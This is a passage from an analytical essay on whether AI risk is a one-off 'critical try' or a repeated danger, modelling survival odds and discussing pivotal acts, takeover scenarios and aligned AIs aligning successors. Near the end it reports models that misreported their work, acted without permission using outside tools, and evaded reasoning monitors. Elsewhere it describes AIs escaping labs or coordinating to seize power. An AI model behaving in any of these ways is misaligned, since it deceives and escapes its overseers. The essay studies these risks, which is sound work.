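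In this model, a higher r has two opposite effects on the value of cutting this century's risk by a given proportion. There is more danger to remove this century, but survivors are less likely to get through the dangerous centuries that follow. The value of the cut peaks when r equals 1/N, where N is the number of dangerous centuries. If the danger lasts ten centuries, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 39 centuries when r is 10%, but only about 27 when r is 20%, so someone who expects the higher risk has less reason to make the cut. If the danger lasts two centuries, the value rises until r reaches 50%. If it lasts only one, the value always rises with r, because survivors face no more dangerous centuries.

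### If there is only one critical try

That last case is the one that matters for the first-critical-try argument, at least if the first critical try is also the last. Let p be the chance that it ends in catastrophe. Cutting p by a fraction f raises humanity's chance of reaching safety by fp, so the gain is about:

f × p × V_SAFE

The table gives the value of cutting p by a tenth, in multiples of the present century's value.

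| Risk per century after a success | p = 20% | p = 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | about 200 | about 900 |
| 1% | 2.0 | 8.9 |
| 20% | 0.08 | 0.36 |

In the top row, preventing catastrophe is worth hundreds of centuries, and it is worth more to someone who puts the risk at 90% than to someone who puts it at 20%, which is the result the pessimist wanted. If value also grows from century to century, preventing catastrophe could be worth much more.

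But the pessimist's advantage comes from measuring the cut as a proportion. Cutting a 90% risk by a tenth removes nine percentage points, while cutting a 20% risk by a tenth removes two. When the danger comes only once, removing one percentage point would gain each person about 100 centuries, whatever p was. In the Simple Model, by contrast, a percentage point is worth less the higher the risk is.

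Which measure is fairer depends on why somebody thinks p is high. If they think developers are neglecting simple precautions, a lot of risk might be easy to remove, and a cut of a tenth could be a reasonable hope. If they think nobody has any idea how to align a superintelligence, a new research programme might remove only a tenth of a percentage point. That would still be worth about 10 centuries, far more than any comparable effort could achieve in the Simple Model.

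The value is much smaller in the bottom row, where the world after a success is as dangerous as Thorstad's pessimist thinks it is now. Even somebody who puts p at 90% would gain only about a third of a century by cutting it by a tenth. Moving from the top row to the bottom one divides the value by 2,500, while raising p from 20% to 90% multiplies it by only 4.5. So for the ethics of existential risk, knowing what happens after a first success is much more important than knowing exactly how likely that success is.

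The two numbers may also be related. Suppose one person puts p at 20% and expects a later risk of 0.01% per century, while another puts p at 90% because they think advanced AI is inherently very hard to control. The second person might well expect it to remain somewhat hard to control after a success. If they put the later risk at 1% per century, cutting p by a tenth of its value is worth about 9 centuries to them, compared with 200 for the first person. Prevention is then worth less to the pessimist, because their reasons for pessimism about the first try also make them expect more danger afterward.

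Cotton-Barratt has a good reply to anyone who doubts such a safe future. Doubters can multiply its value by its probability, without being confident that risk will fall. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that a success would bring the risk per century down to 0.01%, and that otherwise it would be 20%. If p is 20%, cutting it by a tenth is still worth about 20 centuries. This makes the case for prevention more robust than it looks when people only argue about whether the time of perils hypothesis is true. But the case still requires a probability that isn't too small, since at one in a thousand the same cut would be worth about 0.3 of a century.

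### Accepting one risk to escape another

The distinction also affects how fast people should build powerful AI. Ongoing risks are a reason to hurry, because they continue even if progress stops. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that sent the world back to its condition in 1924. People might be safer for a while, but they would then have to live through the past century's nuclear standoffs again, and if this happened enough times, a catastrophe would presumably follow. In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that when some risky technology already exists, the rate of technological growth that minimises total risk is usually above zero.

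Hurrying does less to reduce one-off risks than ongoing ones. If a dangerous experiment carries the same risk whenever someone performs it, doing it earlier only changes when people face that risk. If people could use a delay to make the experiment safer, they have a reason to wait.

The EA Forum post *a simple model of agi deployment risk* weighs these reasons against each other. In its main example, humanity faces an ongoing extinction risk of 0.1% a year from threats that a superintelligent AI could remove. Deploying the AI carries a one-off risk that falls by 10% with each year of further safety work. If that one-off risk is now 5%, waiting a year cuts it by about half a percentage point and adds about a tenth of a point of ongoing risk, so waiting is clearly worth it. The two effects balance once the one-off risk has fallen to about 1%, roughly sixteen years later. Even if the ongoing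 risk were 20% per century, as Thorstad's pessimist supposes, people should wait until the one-off risk was about 2%.

A single government might not wait so long. If it saw a 1% chance each year of being destroyed in a nuclear war, then by the same calculation it would accept a one-off risk of about 9%. The post concludes that better safety techniques could sometimes increase the danger to humanity, because they might make deployment just safe enough to tempt a selfish actor but not safe enough for everyone else.

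In a 2026 paper, Bostrom reaches a much more permissive answer by counting only the interests of people alive today. He compares building superintelligence to heart surgery for a patient who runs a small risk of dying every day without it. The operation carries a much larger risk all at once but could add many years of life. He assumes that people would live an average of 40 more years without superintelligence and about 1,400 more with it, because medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. On those numbers, launching superintelligence immediately would raise people's life expectancy, compared with never launching, as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below 97%.

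This figure is surprisingly high mostly because of the 1,400 years. Bostrom also considers a case where success gives people only 20 extra years, for an average of 60 instead of 40, and the highest acceptable risk falls to 33%.

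## What a first success must do to end the danger

Bostrom's comparison with heart surgery works because the patient needs only one operation. If surgeons had to repeat it every year at the same risk, few patients would live long enough to enjoy the benefit. Anyone who treats AI as a one-off risk therefore has to explain why humanity will need to survive only one critical try.

The first-critical-try argument doesn't explain what a first success must do to end the danger, because its premises cover only what happens after a failure. A skydiver's parachute has to work on the first jump, but landing safely doesn't make the next jump safe.

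### The missing premise

To show that success ends the danger, the argument has to include a further premise, which is that the first success will prevent every later critical try or make it harmless. The completed argument would go roughly like this:

1. At some point, people will run an AI system that could kill everyone.
2. If that system is misaligned, it will kill everyone, and nobody will be left to try again.
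3. If it is aligned, humanity will survive the first critical try.
4. After that, either nobody will run another system that could kill everyone, or any misaligned system they run will do no irreversible harm.
5. So if humanity survives the first critical try, misaligned AI will never destroy it.
6. So the danger from misaligned AI ends with the first critical try.

Step 4 is the missing premise. People usually stress step 2, the finality of failure, but the conclusion follows from the other steps without it. Because failure would be final, there is good reason to fear the first critical try, but that doesn't justify relaxing after a success.

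People can easily assume step 4 without stating it. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, quotes the economist Talbot Page's remark that "there is only one 'trial'", because a catastrophic hypothesis is either true or false. The paper then argues that superintelligence won't kill us if it is impossible or if we survive the transition to it, so we have a decent chance in the long run. Page's remark fits a single unknown fact, such as whether a new chemical is poisonous or whether superintelligence is possible. But people could align one superintelligence and fail to align the next, so surviving the first does not settle what the others will do.

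### Stopping everyone else

In points 4 to 7 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that surviving the first try would not be enough to end the danger, because the first aligned system would also have to deal with everyone else who is building AI.

Chips that can run AI are everywhere, and researchers keep improving and publishing the algorithms. Yudkowsky therefore expects weaker and weaker groups, with a smaller and smaller share of the world's computing power, to become able to destroy the world. He thinks that even if all the most powerful developers agreed to hold back, they would only delay this, unless hardware and software progress both stopped worldwide.

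So a developer can't solve the problem by building something harmless. Yudkowsky's example is a sponge, which is very safe and easy to make but won't stop Facebook's AI laboratory from destroying the world six months later. He thinks the same of more useful but equally mild projects, such as a chatbot that improves public debate by posting scientifically literate arguments on Twitter.

This is why he wants a pivotal act. He doesn't recommend burning all the GPUs, partly because the microscopic machines that did it would have to find chips in a very complicated environment, which would make the system needlessly hard to align. He uses the example because it would take slightly more power than the real task, and because he expects all the real candidates to remain politically unacceptable.

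Yudkowsky says that no "pivotal weak act" exists, meaning that a weaker, safer system could not end the danger. People can't stop all the other developers now, because those developers would resist and are about as capable as anyone trying to stop them. A system that could overcome them would have to do things its makers could not have worked out themselves, and he thinks any system that powerful would be dangerous if misaligned.

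Even if Yudkowsky is right that every system able to stop the rivals could also kill everyone, some systems might be able to kill everyone without being able to stop the rivals. One of his examples of a critical try is a system that could break into enough computers to build something smarter than itself. If that system is aligned and leaves the computers alone, everyone survives, but no one yet has a system that can burn all the GPUs. Someone will have to build a stronger one, and running it will be another critical try. The pivotal act might therefore come several critical tries after the first.

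The act's effect would also have to last. If every GPU in the world burned tonight, people would still know how to make more. Yudkowsky mostly talks about preventing a disaster that would otherwise come within six months to three years, but an act that delayed the disaster by only a few years would leave the danger in place. Something would have to keep preventing people from building dangerous systems.

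A first success might end the danger by creating what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single power that governs the whole world. Thorstad is referring to this idea when he mentions the argument that AI will end the time of perils, and *Extinction risk and longtermism* suggests that a benign superintelligent singleton might neutralise the other existential risks. A singleton could prevent later critical tries as long as it stayed aligned and in charge.

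### A head start

The first aligned AI might not need to stop people from building a hostile one if it could defeat the hostile one afterwards. A reader argued this in reply to Thorstad when he posted his paper's main ideas online. The reader saw nuclear war and engineered pandemics as roughly constant risks for each human settlement, but AI as a "one-off risk". In this view, the first superhuman AI will either wipe people out or not. If they survive, they will have an AI that can match any later one and has been running for longer, so a later AI will find it hard to destroy them. The reader concludes that the danger from AI has a "built-in time-of-perilsness", meaning that it is brief by nature.

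Another reader similarly argued that any AI able to wipe out humans on several planets could also, if aligned, greatly reduce existential risk. Carl Shulman's list in the EA Forum's entry on the time of perils relies partly on the same idea.

This seems to be the most natural defence of the missing premise, and it does not require anyone to take over the world. But matching an attacker is enough only if defence is about as easy as attack. Yudkowsky imagines a hostile AI emailing DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order, and persuading an unsuspecting person to mix the proteins in a beaker. The resulting machines spread through the atmosphere, hide in people's bloodstreams and kill everyone within the same second. An equally intelligent defender that noticed a second later would be too late. It would need to have watched the laboratories or protected billions of people beforehand,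 while the attacker has to find only one gap.

People would also have to give the aligned AI this job. A system used to write software for a bank may be clever enough to catch a hostile AI, but it won't catch one unless its owners give it the access and computers it needs. Tighter restrictions on aligned systems therefore also limit how well those systems can protect people.

Restrictions could also shrink the lead. Suppose an aligned AI doubles in power every six months and starts a year before a hostile one, so it is four times as powerful when the hostile one appears. If the hostile AI also doubles every six months, it will never catch up. If it doubles every five months, perhaps because its developers skip the safety checks, it will catch up six years after the aligned AI started.

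The lead might instead grow. An AI that already controls most of the world's computers and money can use them to get more, while a newcomer has only what is left. So it matters a great deal whether the aligned AI uses its head start to make it harder for a hostile AI to gain power. Christiano thinks aligned systems could do this without any pivotal act.

### Reducing the danger gradually

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano calls the notion of a pivotal act misguided. He thinks aligned AI systems could shorten the dangerous period by advancing alignment research and by convincingly demonstrating that misaligned AI is a threat. They could also consume the "free energy" that a misaligned AI might otherwise use to grow explosively. None of these contributions has to be decisive on its own.

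Free energy here means easy opportunities to gain power. For instance, a hostile AI might make money by doing work that no other AI is doing yet, or take over computers with weak security. Both would be much harder if aligned systems were already doing that work and had secured those computers.

Christiano also objects to pivotal acts on political grounds. A company that could destroy every GPU on Earth would probably have a decisive strategic advantage. Yudkowsky imagines it using this power for something fairly limited, such as restricting access to powerful computers. But the company could just as easily dictate a new world order, and Christiano says existing states would be right to see it as a threat to their existence. He thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how hard it would be for a company to secretly take over the world and how strongly governments would respond to that possibility.

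Christiano thinks ordinary politics is a better bet. Persuading governments to restrict powerful computers would be an unusual success by historical standards, but he thinks the odds of it are much higher than the odds Yudkowsky gives humanity of surviving. If building a system that can burn all the GPUs will almost certainly kill everyone, as Yudkowsky believes, it seems odd to prefer that plan to lobbying.

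These objections also suggest that a pivotal act could replace the danger from misaligned AI with another danger. A small group that seized control of the world might permanently ruin humanity's prospects even if its AI did exactly what the group wanted, and that would also be an existential catastrophe. Governments might also start a war to prevent the takeover.

Yudkowsky's best reply is that good alignment research won't stop a careless developer who ignores it. How much this matters depends on how far ahead of everyone else that developer could get. Christiano expects that before any AI can easily overpower humanity with nanotechnology, other systems will either have killed people by more mundane means or have radically advanced human research. If those earlier systems are aligned, there will already be defenders almost as capable as the careless developer's AI. But if one system could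 suddenly get far ahead of the rest, it might find many opportunities that nobody had used.

The gradual route also depends on whether people can trust the research that AI systems produce. Christiano reads Yudkowsky as saying that people could not check it, and replies that in virtually every field, checking a result is much easier than coming up with it. His reply is strong for a mathematical proof or a faster chip, but weaker for a method of keeping an AI harmless once it is able to take over, because nobody can safely test the method in those conditions.

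Christiano's own doubts about institutions may be a bigger problem for this route, because a convincing demonstration of the danger is useful only if people act on it. He doesn't expect a strong consensus about the danger until AI systems already pose a meaningful existential risk each year. Even with a consensus, he thinks there is a good chance that the world would respond in a totally unproductive way. In 2019 he gave even odds that humanity would rise to the challenge of a new problem with very high stakes, and the response to COVID made him less confident.

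Even if all of this went well, it would not quite supply the missing premise that the first aligned system ends the danger. Christiano claims only that aligned systems can greatly reduce the risk from misaligned ones. On his view, the danger might fade over a series of tries, as better research and fewer easy opportunities made each try less risky. Humanity could then have a short time of perils that continued past the first critical try.

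### What counts as success

Whether the missing premise is plausible also depends on what people mean by success. Yudkowsky's standard, less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, is deliberately low. He doesn't require a mathematical proof of safety or an AI that shares human values exactly, and he writes that "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment".

He says nearly all the difficulty is in getting the chance of killing everyone below near-certainty. If developers managed that, he thinks they could probably get it below 5% with only slightly more effort.

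A system with a 49% chance of killing everyone would meet Yudkowsky's standard. If people needed two such systems, they would have only about a 26% chance of surviving both. The standard makes sense for Yudkowsky because he combines it with a pivotal task, which is supposed to make the second system unnecessary. Without that task, meeting the standard would help people survive only the first dangerous episode.

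Even a single system may not stay safe. In point 9 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky compares an AI doing something pivotal to a nuclear reactor core, which will melt down unless people actively maintain the features that prevent it. The AI remains able to kill everyone for as long as it runs, and people survive because its design stops it. In Bostrom's terms, first switching on such a system is a one-off risk, but keeping it running is an ongoing one.

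If an aligned AI guards the world against other AI systems, and has a 1% chance each year of failing in a way that destroys humanity, the chance of disaster within a century is about 63%. If the yearly chance is one in a thousand, the chance within a century is still nearly 10%. To get the risk down to 0.01% per century, the level at which preventing catastrophe was worth hundreds of centuries, the yearly chance would have to be about one in a million, which is far lower than Yudkowsky's standard requires.

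Another of Thorstad's readers doubted that an AI that refrained from killing everyone would be enough to end the danger. It might not keep good values for several million years, or cooperate with AIs with different values in distant space colonies. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that examined the case for a time of perils, points out that aligned AI would also have to solve the other existential risks and "keep them solved indefinitely".

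People could avoid the upkeep by switching the AI off after its pivotal act, but then its work would have to last without the AI guarding it. They might use the time to learn much more about alignment. A pivotal act followed by a shutdown would remove the deadline, but whoever built the next superintelligence would still have no room for mistakes.

The table shows what a first success would have to achieve in each case for the danger from misaligned AI to end there.

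| How the danger ends | What the first success would have to achieve |
|---|---|
| Pivotal act, then shutdown | The AI completes one enormous task without killing everyone, and the effects last without it |
| Singleton | The AI stays aligned and in charge indefinitely |
| Head start | The AI stays aligned, stays strong enough to defeat every later rival, and has permission to do so |
| Gradual route | People gain methods and defences that protect them from all later systems, including those of careless developers |

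All of these are harder than surviving the first critical try, so someone who puts the chance of survival at 80% should put the chance of lasting safety lower. Suppose half of all first successes would bring the risk down to 0.01% per century, and half would leave it at 20% per century. Cutting the risk from the first try by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, then adds about 100 centuries of expected survival. Cutting the chance that a success fails to last by a tenth, from 50% to 45%, adds about 400. The second cut may be harder to make, but on these numbers people have at least as much reason to plan for what happens after the first aligned system as to make sure it is aligned.

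## Why the first critical try may not be the last

Unless someone stops them, people will keep building powerful AI systems after the first aligned one, and each could be another critical try. Carlsmith again uses bottled water to make the point. Someone who never wants an upset stomach from bottled water needs every bottle to be clean, not just the first.

Carlsmith adds that after aligning one AI able to take over the world, people might build a more powerful one that could also take over. They might not know when the first critical try was happening. A clearer definition of a try would help in working out how many humanity faces.

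### Four ways AI could be able to take over

Carlsmith ties the first critical try to a decisive strategic advantage, which either a single AI or a set of AIs can have. He describes four kinds of advantage, which differ in whether the danger comes at one moment, at a series of moments or all the time.

The usual scenario involves one AI that could take over alone. The danger starts when the AI becomes strong enough to do so and lasts as long as it keeps running with that much power. Each later system that could also take over alone creates another critical try, so there will be a series of them unless something stops the later systems.

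The length of the series depends partly on what counts as one AI. Roughly, Carlsmith treats copies as a single agent if they share an origin and work towards the same results in the world. He suggests that an altruistic person's clones would be the same agent in this sense, but a selfish person's would not, because each would pursue its own interests. A thousand copies of one model might therefore be one agent, along with any successor that they trained to share their goals. Models from two companies would be separate agents, even if their goals happened to be similar.

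Carlsmith thinks people might be able to avoid this kind of advantage, and that they should try to. The rest of the world would have to stay strong enough to defeat any single AI, which means spreading power among many systems, constantly improving defences and not letting one system get far ahead. If that worked, no AI could ever take over alone, and there would be no critical tries of this kind.

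People may need AI to hold other AI in check. They might need a superintelligent security system to defend against a superintelligent hacker, or an AI-run army to defend against another. If the attacking and defending AIs coordinated, they might then be able to take over together. People could rely partly on their own work, on software that doesn't pursue goals, and on technology they can verify themselves. But Carlsmith thinks people will probably still need powerful AI agents to restrain other powerful AI agents eventually.

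This does not quite mean that those agents could take over, because they might have no way to plan together. People could try to stop them from communicating privately, though Carlsmith expects this to be difficult with highly superintelligent systems whose interactions humans can't understand.

A group's ability to take over lasts over time, and it changes whenever somebody adds an AI to the group or lets two of its members talk. Carlsmith notes that some groups of humans may already have a similar ability, at least within a single country. For example, the soldiers of many countries could probably seize power if they all agreed to. If the army stayed loyal for the first year, that would not mean the country had passed its critical try.

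AIs might also disempower everyone without coordinating, if enough of them sought power within a short time. This wouldn't have to happen by chance, since a war or a natural disaster could give many of them the same opportunity at once. Or one AI might openly try to seize power, and others might join in because they wanted a share of the gains or expected people to tighten security afterwards. Carlsmith also quotes a scenario from Christiano in which a few automated systems go wrong after a local shock. Their failures make the shock worse and cause more systems to fail, until nobody can recover.

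This vulnerability also lasts, but it is worst during crises, so a year in which nobody built a new model could still be very dangerous. Carlsmith thinks this kind is harder to avoid than the kind that requires coordination, because stopping the AIs from communicating would not be enough.

Finally, the same thing could happen over a long time. Suppose one AI escapes from a laboratory and copies itself onto servers in one country, and months later another AI does so elsewhere, without knowing about the first. If this happens often enough and people can't contain it, they may end up with no power, even if the AIs are fighting each other. This is also a lasting condition, with no decisive moment. The long period makes catastrophe easier in one way, because the AIs don't have to act so close together in time. But it also gives people time to deal with each escape before the next, so Carlsmith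 thinks this kind of vulnerability is easier to avoid than the short-term kind.

| What could disempower everyone | When the danger is present |
|---|---|
| One AI acting alone | From the moment it is strong enough, and again with each later AI that is strong enough |
| Several AIs coordinating | For as long as they are able to coordinate and win |
| Several AIs acting within a short time, without coordinating | For as long as people could not recover, and most of all in a crisis |
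| Several AIs acting over a long time, without coordinating | For as long as people fail to contain them one by one |

Only the top row looks much like a single test, and only if no second AI becomes strong enough. In the other rows, people could survive the first day and be in just as much danger the next day.

One of Carlsmith's readers thought that even this list left out a gradual loss of control. Humans might lose meaningful control as more capable AI replaces them in making decisions, before any AI or group of AIs is able to take over. An AI takeover would then result from that loss of control, and it would be hard to identify a critical try that caused it.

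### There may be no threshold

Carlsmith points out that an AI's ability to take over is a matter of probability, not all or nothing, as assumed so far. Any attempt would have some chance of succeeding, so there may be no particular point at which an AI gains a decisive strategic advantage, just a succession of systems, each more likely to succeed than the one before.

Suppose developers run ten systems in turn. A takeover attempt by the first would have a 10% chance of success, one by the second a 20% chance, and so on up to 100% for the tenth. Suppose also that each system has a one in ten chance of being misaligned, and a misaligned system always makes one attempt. The risk of catastrophe is then 1% from the first system, 2% from the second and 10% from the tenth.

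If only the tenth system counts as a "critical try", then humanity faces one critical try with a 10% risk. But the chance that one of the nine earlier systems takes over is about 37%, and the total risk from all ten is about 43%. Where we start counting greatly affects how dangerous the first critical try seems, but it doesn't change the total risk.

These figures assume that people learn nothing from a failed attempt, which is too pessimistic. If the first failed attempt always led people to fix the problem completely, the total risk would fall from 43% to about 30%, though this assumes that misaligned AIs don't wait for better odds.

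So the claim that nobody can learn from a failure also becomes true gradually. People would usually survive an alignment failure in the earliest of these systems and could try again, but they would never survive one in the last of them.

The lack of a threshold is one reason people may not notice the first critical try. Another is that they may be wrong about what a system can do. Carlsmith expects that, in the near term, many arguments for running a system will be based on the claim that it could not cause a disaster even if it tried. If developers rely on that claim and it is false, people are depending on the system's motives without knowing it.

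This makes it difficult to know when the danger has passed. If developers run ten very capable systems and nothing terrible happens, humanity may have survived ten critical tries, or all ten systems may have been too weak to count as one. Nobody could safely say that the first critical try was over without knowing which was true.

### The arithmetic of repeated tries

Let p₁ be the chance that the first critical try ends in catastrophe. Let p₂ be the chance that the second does, given that humanity survived the first, and so on. The chance of surviving n tries is:

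Sₙ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The tries do not have to be independent. If surviving the first is a sign that the second will go well, p₂ is lower.

If humanity faces ten critical tries with a 10% risk each, it has about a 35% chance of surviving them all. At 20% each, the ten tries together are about as dangerous as a single try with a 90% risk. Someone who thinks Yudkowsky is much too pessimistic about the first try could therefore still agree with him about humanity's overall chances, if they expected ten tries and didn't expect the risk to fall from one to the next.

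When there are many tries, each has to be very safe. To have a 90% chance of surviving a hundred of them, humanity would need to keep the risk of each to about one in a thousand.

If the tries never end, any constant risk will eventually bring the chance of survival as close to zero as anyone cares to calculate. The risk has to fall, but it can fall forever and still not fall fast enough. Suppose the risks are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The chance of survival is then:

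1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × n/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 1)

Every number cancels except the first numerator and the last denominator. By the hundredth try the risk is down to about 1%, but humanity had only about a 1% chance of getting that far. As the tries continue, the chance of surviving all of them approaches zero.

If the risks are instead 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the chance of surviving n tries is (n + 2)/(2n + 2). The chance of surviving each try has the form 1 − 1/k², which equals (k − 1)(k + 1)/k², so most of the terms again cancel when these chances are multiplied. The result is 75% after one try and about 55% after ten, and it stays above 50% however many tries there are.

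| Risk on each try | Chance of surviving 1 | 10 | 100 | Endless tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% every time | 90% | 35% | 0.003% | 0 |
| 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … | 50% | 9% | 1% | 0 |
| 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, … | 75% | 55% | 50.5% | 50% |
| 10%, then half as much each time | 90% | 81% | 81% | 81% |

As long as no single try is certain to end in catastrophe, the chance of surviving endless tries stays above zero if the risks of each try add up to a finite sum, and falls to zero if they don't. This applies Trammell and Aschenbrenner's condition for risk over time to a sequence of tries.

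The number 1 − p is never more than e⁻ᵖ, so the chance of surviving n tries is at most e raised to the power −(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ). If the sum of the risks grows without limit, this falls to zero. If the sum is finite, the risks still to come eventually add up to less than one half. The chance that any of those remaining tries ends in catastrophe is at most the sum of their risks, so anyone who gets that far has at least an even chance of surviving all the rest.

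The series 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + ... adds up to about 0.64. The series 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... grows without limit, but so slowly that its first million terms add up to only about 13.4. So for a long time it could be hard to tell, just from watching the risk decline, whether humanity was on course to survive.

The total risk depends on the number of critical tries as well as the risk of each. Suppose AI companies together made four critical tries a year. At a risk of 1% each, humanity would have less than a 2% chance of surviving a century. To bring the total risk down to 0.01% per century, the companies would have to reduce the risk of each try to about one in four million. If they made only one try every ten years, a risk of one in 100,000 per try would be enough. A pivotal act is meant to lower the total risk by reducing the number of later tries, ideally to zero, however risky each would have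 been.

The same formula works for lasting dangers if each year counts as a try. If a group of AIs could take over at any time and had a 0.5% chance of doing so each year, humanity would have about a 61% chance of going a century without a takeover.

None of this shows that there will be many critical tries, or that the later ones will be as risky as the first. That depends on how much people learn from one system to the next and how well the systems they have already aligned can protect them. But people can't conclude much about humanity's long-run chances from an estimate of p₁ unless they also estimate the probabilities for later tries.

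### Checking each new model

Companies already have to find out whether each new model is aligned. For example, when OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its *Safety overview* (2026) described the model as better aligned than an earlier one, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation using more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour.

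Less than four weeks later, OpenAI scrapped the planned October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported that the new model was better at finishing difficult tasks without human help. But Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told Zeff that it was worse than its predecessor in two areas. It was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it would push ahead with a task without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even if that might be unsafe.

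OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Mowshowitz (2026) reviews the company's findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

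Mowshowitz, who had already thought GPT-6 Astra "pretty misaligned," is not reassured by the similar scores. He expects tests to become more misleading as models improve and the problem to get harder, so he takes an unchanged score to mean that developers are falling behind. The scores alone don't show this, but a good result is harder to interpret when the model can tell it is being tested.

GPT-6.1 Astra was more capable than GPT-6 Astra but in some respects less aligned, which suggests that developers can't solve alignment once and carry the solution over to later models. OpenAI knew about the decline only because it had tested the new model separately, and it expects to keep needing new evidence. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day it cancelled the release, says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue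 any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. It warns that this documentation will be hard to make as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, because of the "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability".

Even one model can meet several new situations. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets out different precautions for three stages. Developers isolate the model during research, test its alignment and monitor it closely when staff use it, and guard against large-scale misuse and misalignment after public release. A model that was harmless in isolation might do far more damage with access to the company's computers, and more still with millions of users. If the model were powerful enough, each move to a new stage could be a separate critical try.

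There is no sign that any of these models was a critical try. OpenAI found the problems with GPT-6.1 Astra, withheld it, and released a different model seven weeks later. This is trial and error as in other fields, and it would have been impossible after a failed critical try. The case is evidence that alignment can get worse from one model to the next, but it gives no estimate of p₁ or any later risk.

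Cancelling a release would also be too late for some models. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, quotes Jain as saying that OpenAI wants development to be safe whether a model stays in the company or goes to users. Since GPT-6 Astra, the company has required models to pass an alignment evaluation before its staff can use them. But researchers have to run a model to evaluate it, and a critical try begins when somebody runs a dangerous system, even if they never sell it. If a model could break out of its test environment and take over, evaluating it would be the critical try.

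## Whether each later try is safer

If people survive one critical try, the next might be much safer or just as dangerous, depending on why the first was dangerous. Pessimists give several reasons for expecting alignment to fail, and a success would remove some of them but not others.

### What a success would change

The first-critical-try argument relies on the fact that nobody can get feedback from a dangerous system without running one. A successful first try would largely remove this problem. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky illustrates the problem with the history of neural networks. For decades, most networks used sigmoids, fragile functions that work badly in networks with many layers. Researchers then found that a much simpler function, which just turns negative numbers into zero, worked far better. Yudkowsky fears that people will have to align the first dangerous system with the equivalent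 of sigmoids, because they won't yet know which simple methods work.

After a success, researchers would know of one method that had worked on a system able to kill everyone, and they could study that system for as long as they liked. If it was strong enough to contain weaker misaligned systems, they could build some of those on purpose to see how they fail. Some experiments that would have risked killing everyone before the first success would therefore no longer be critical tries.

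But one success doesn't show how reliable a method is. The type of reactor that exploded at Chernobyl had worked for many years, as Yudkowsky points out in *Irretrievability*. According to one commenter, at least two people had already worked out how it could explode and described this in classified reports. Fixing the design seemed too expensive, so operators got manuals with instructions to avoid the dangerous conditions, but the control room didn't display the number they needed to do this. Years of safe operation showed only that the reactors were safe in the conditions they had run in so far.

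Pessimists also think that alignment may be hard at every new level of capability, even after one success. Another commenter on *Irretrievability* imagines people facing a series of asteroids. They see the first one ten years ahead and deflect it with nuclear weapons. They see the second only six months ahead, so they have to work much faster. The third is too big for all the nuclear weapons in the world to deflect. People could solve one problem and still be unprepared for the next.

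More of the lessons from one AI system will apply to the next if the next is only slightly more capable. But smaller steps also mean more steps, and possibly more critical tries. Replacing one big step with ten small ones reduces the total risk only if each small step carries less than about a tenth of the big step's risk.

The remaining reason for pessimism is that some developers will be careless, perhaps because they are racing against others. *Types of Handoff to AIs* considers it plausible that companies and politicians will let AI systems automate AI research and will deploy them in the military, even if the evidence can't rule out that the systems are scheming. It adds that things could plausibly, though perhaps not probably, turn out all right anyway. If they do, people might well become more willing to take such risks.

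A success could still help if it produced a method that was cheap and easy to copy. Carlsmith notes that nearly all developers have a reason to avoid losing control of their own AI, so sharing safety techniques might make even careless developers safer. But some developers might still ignore the method or use it badly. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* warns that people could "fumble the ball and die" even if alignment turns out to be easy.

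Suppose the first try carries a 40% risk, and half of that comes from the lack of feedback. If a success removed only that half, every later try would carry a 20% risk, and humanity would have about an 11% chance of surviving the next ten. So if there are many tries to come, one drop in risk after the first success is not enough, and the risk has to keep falling.

### Letting aligned AIs do the work

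The main hope is that aligned AI systems will align their own successors. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith suggests aiming first for an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product, a term he borrows from Jan Leike), which is an AI that can safely do alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Anyone who could align a superintelligence could also build an alignment MVP, so the MVP should be no harder and might be a lot easier.

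Such AIs could also do the research much faster than people. Carlsmith thinks this could be essential, because other AI systems will be speeding up work on capabilities. If alignment research still depends on a few slow humans, they will probably run out of time.

Aligned AIs that failed to align the next generation could still help by warning people that they didn't know how. Carlsmith thinks humans would be unlikely to do better. The warning would give everyone a good reason to stop, though a reckless competitor might ignore it.

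Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026) discusses going further by letting AIs do virtually all the work of building more capable, aligned successors, while also managing other risks and making strategic decisions. The hope is for a "Basin of Good Deference", in which the first AIs to take over this work improve their own alignment and wisdom. They wouldn't need to start out perfect, just as a marble doesn't need to start at the bottom of a bowl to end up there.

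However, if the first AIs fall slightly short of what is needed to make their successors safer, each later try becomes riskier. Suppose the first critical try has a 10% risk. If each generation of AIs halves the risk for the next, humanity has about an 81% chance of surviving ten tries. If each generation is slightly worse at making the next one safe, and the risk rises by a tenth of its value each time, the chance is about 17%. Surviving the first try wouldn't show which case holds, because the risk on that try is the same in both.

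In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano raises an objection himself: "if humans don't solve alignment, then why think AIs will solve it?" He agrees that help from AI doesn't make the problem go away, but he expects that by the time AIs can double the pace of AI research, they can also greatly speed up alignment research.

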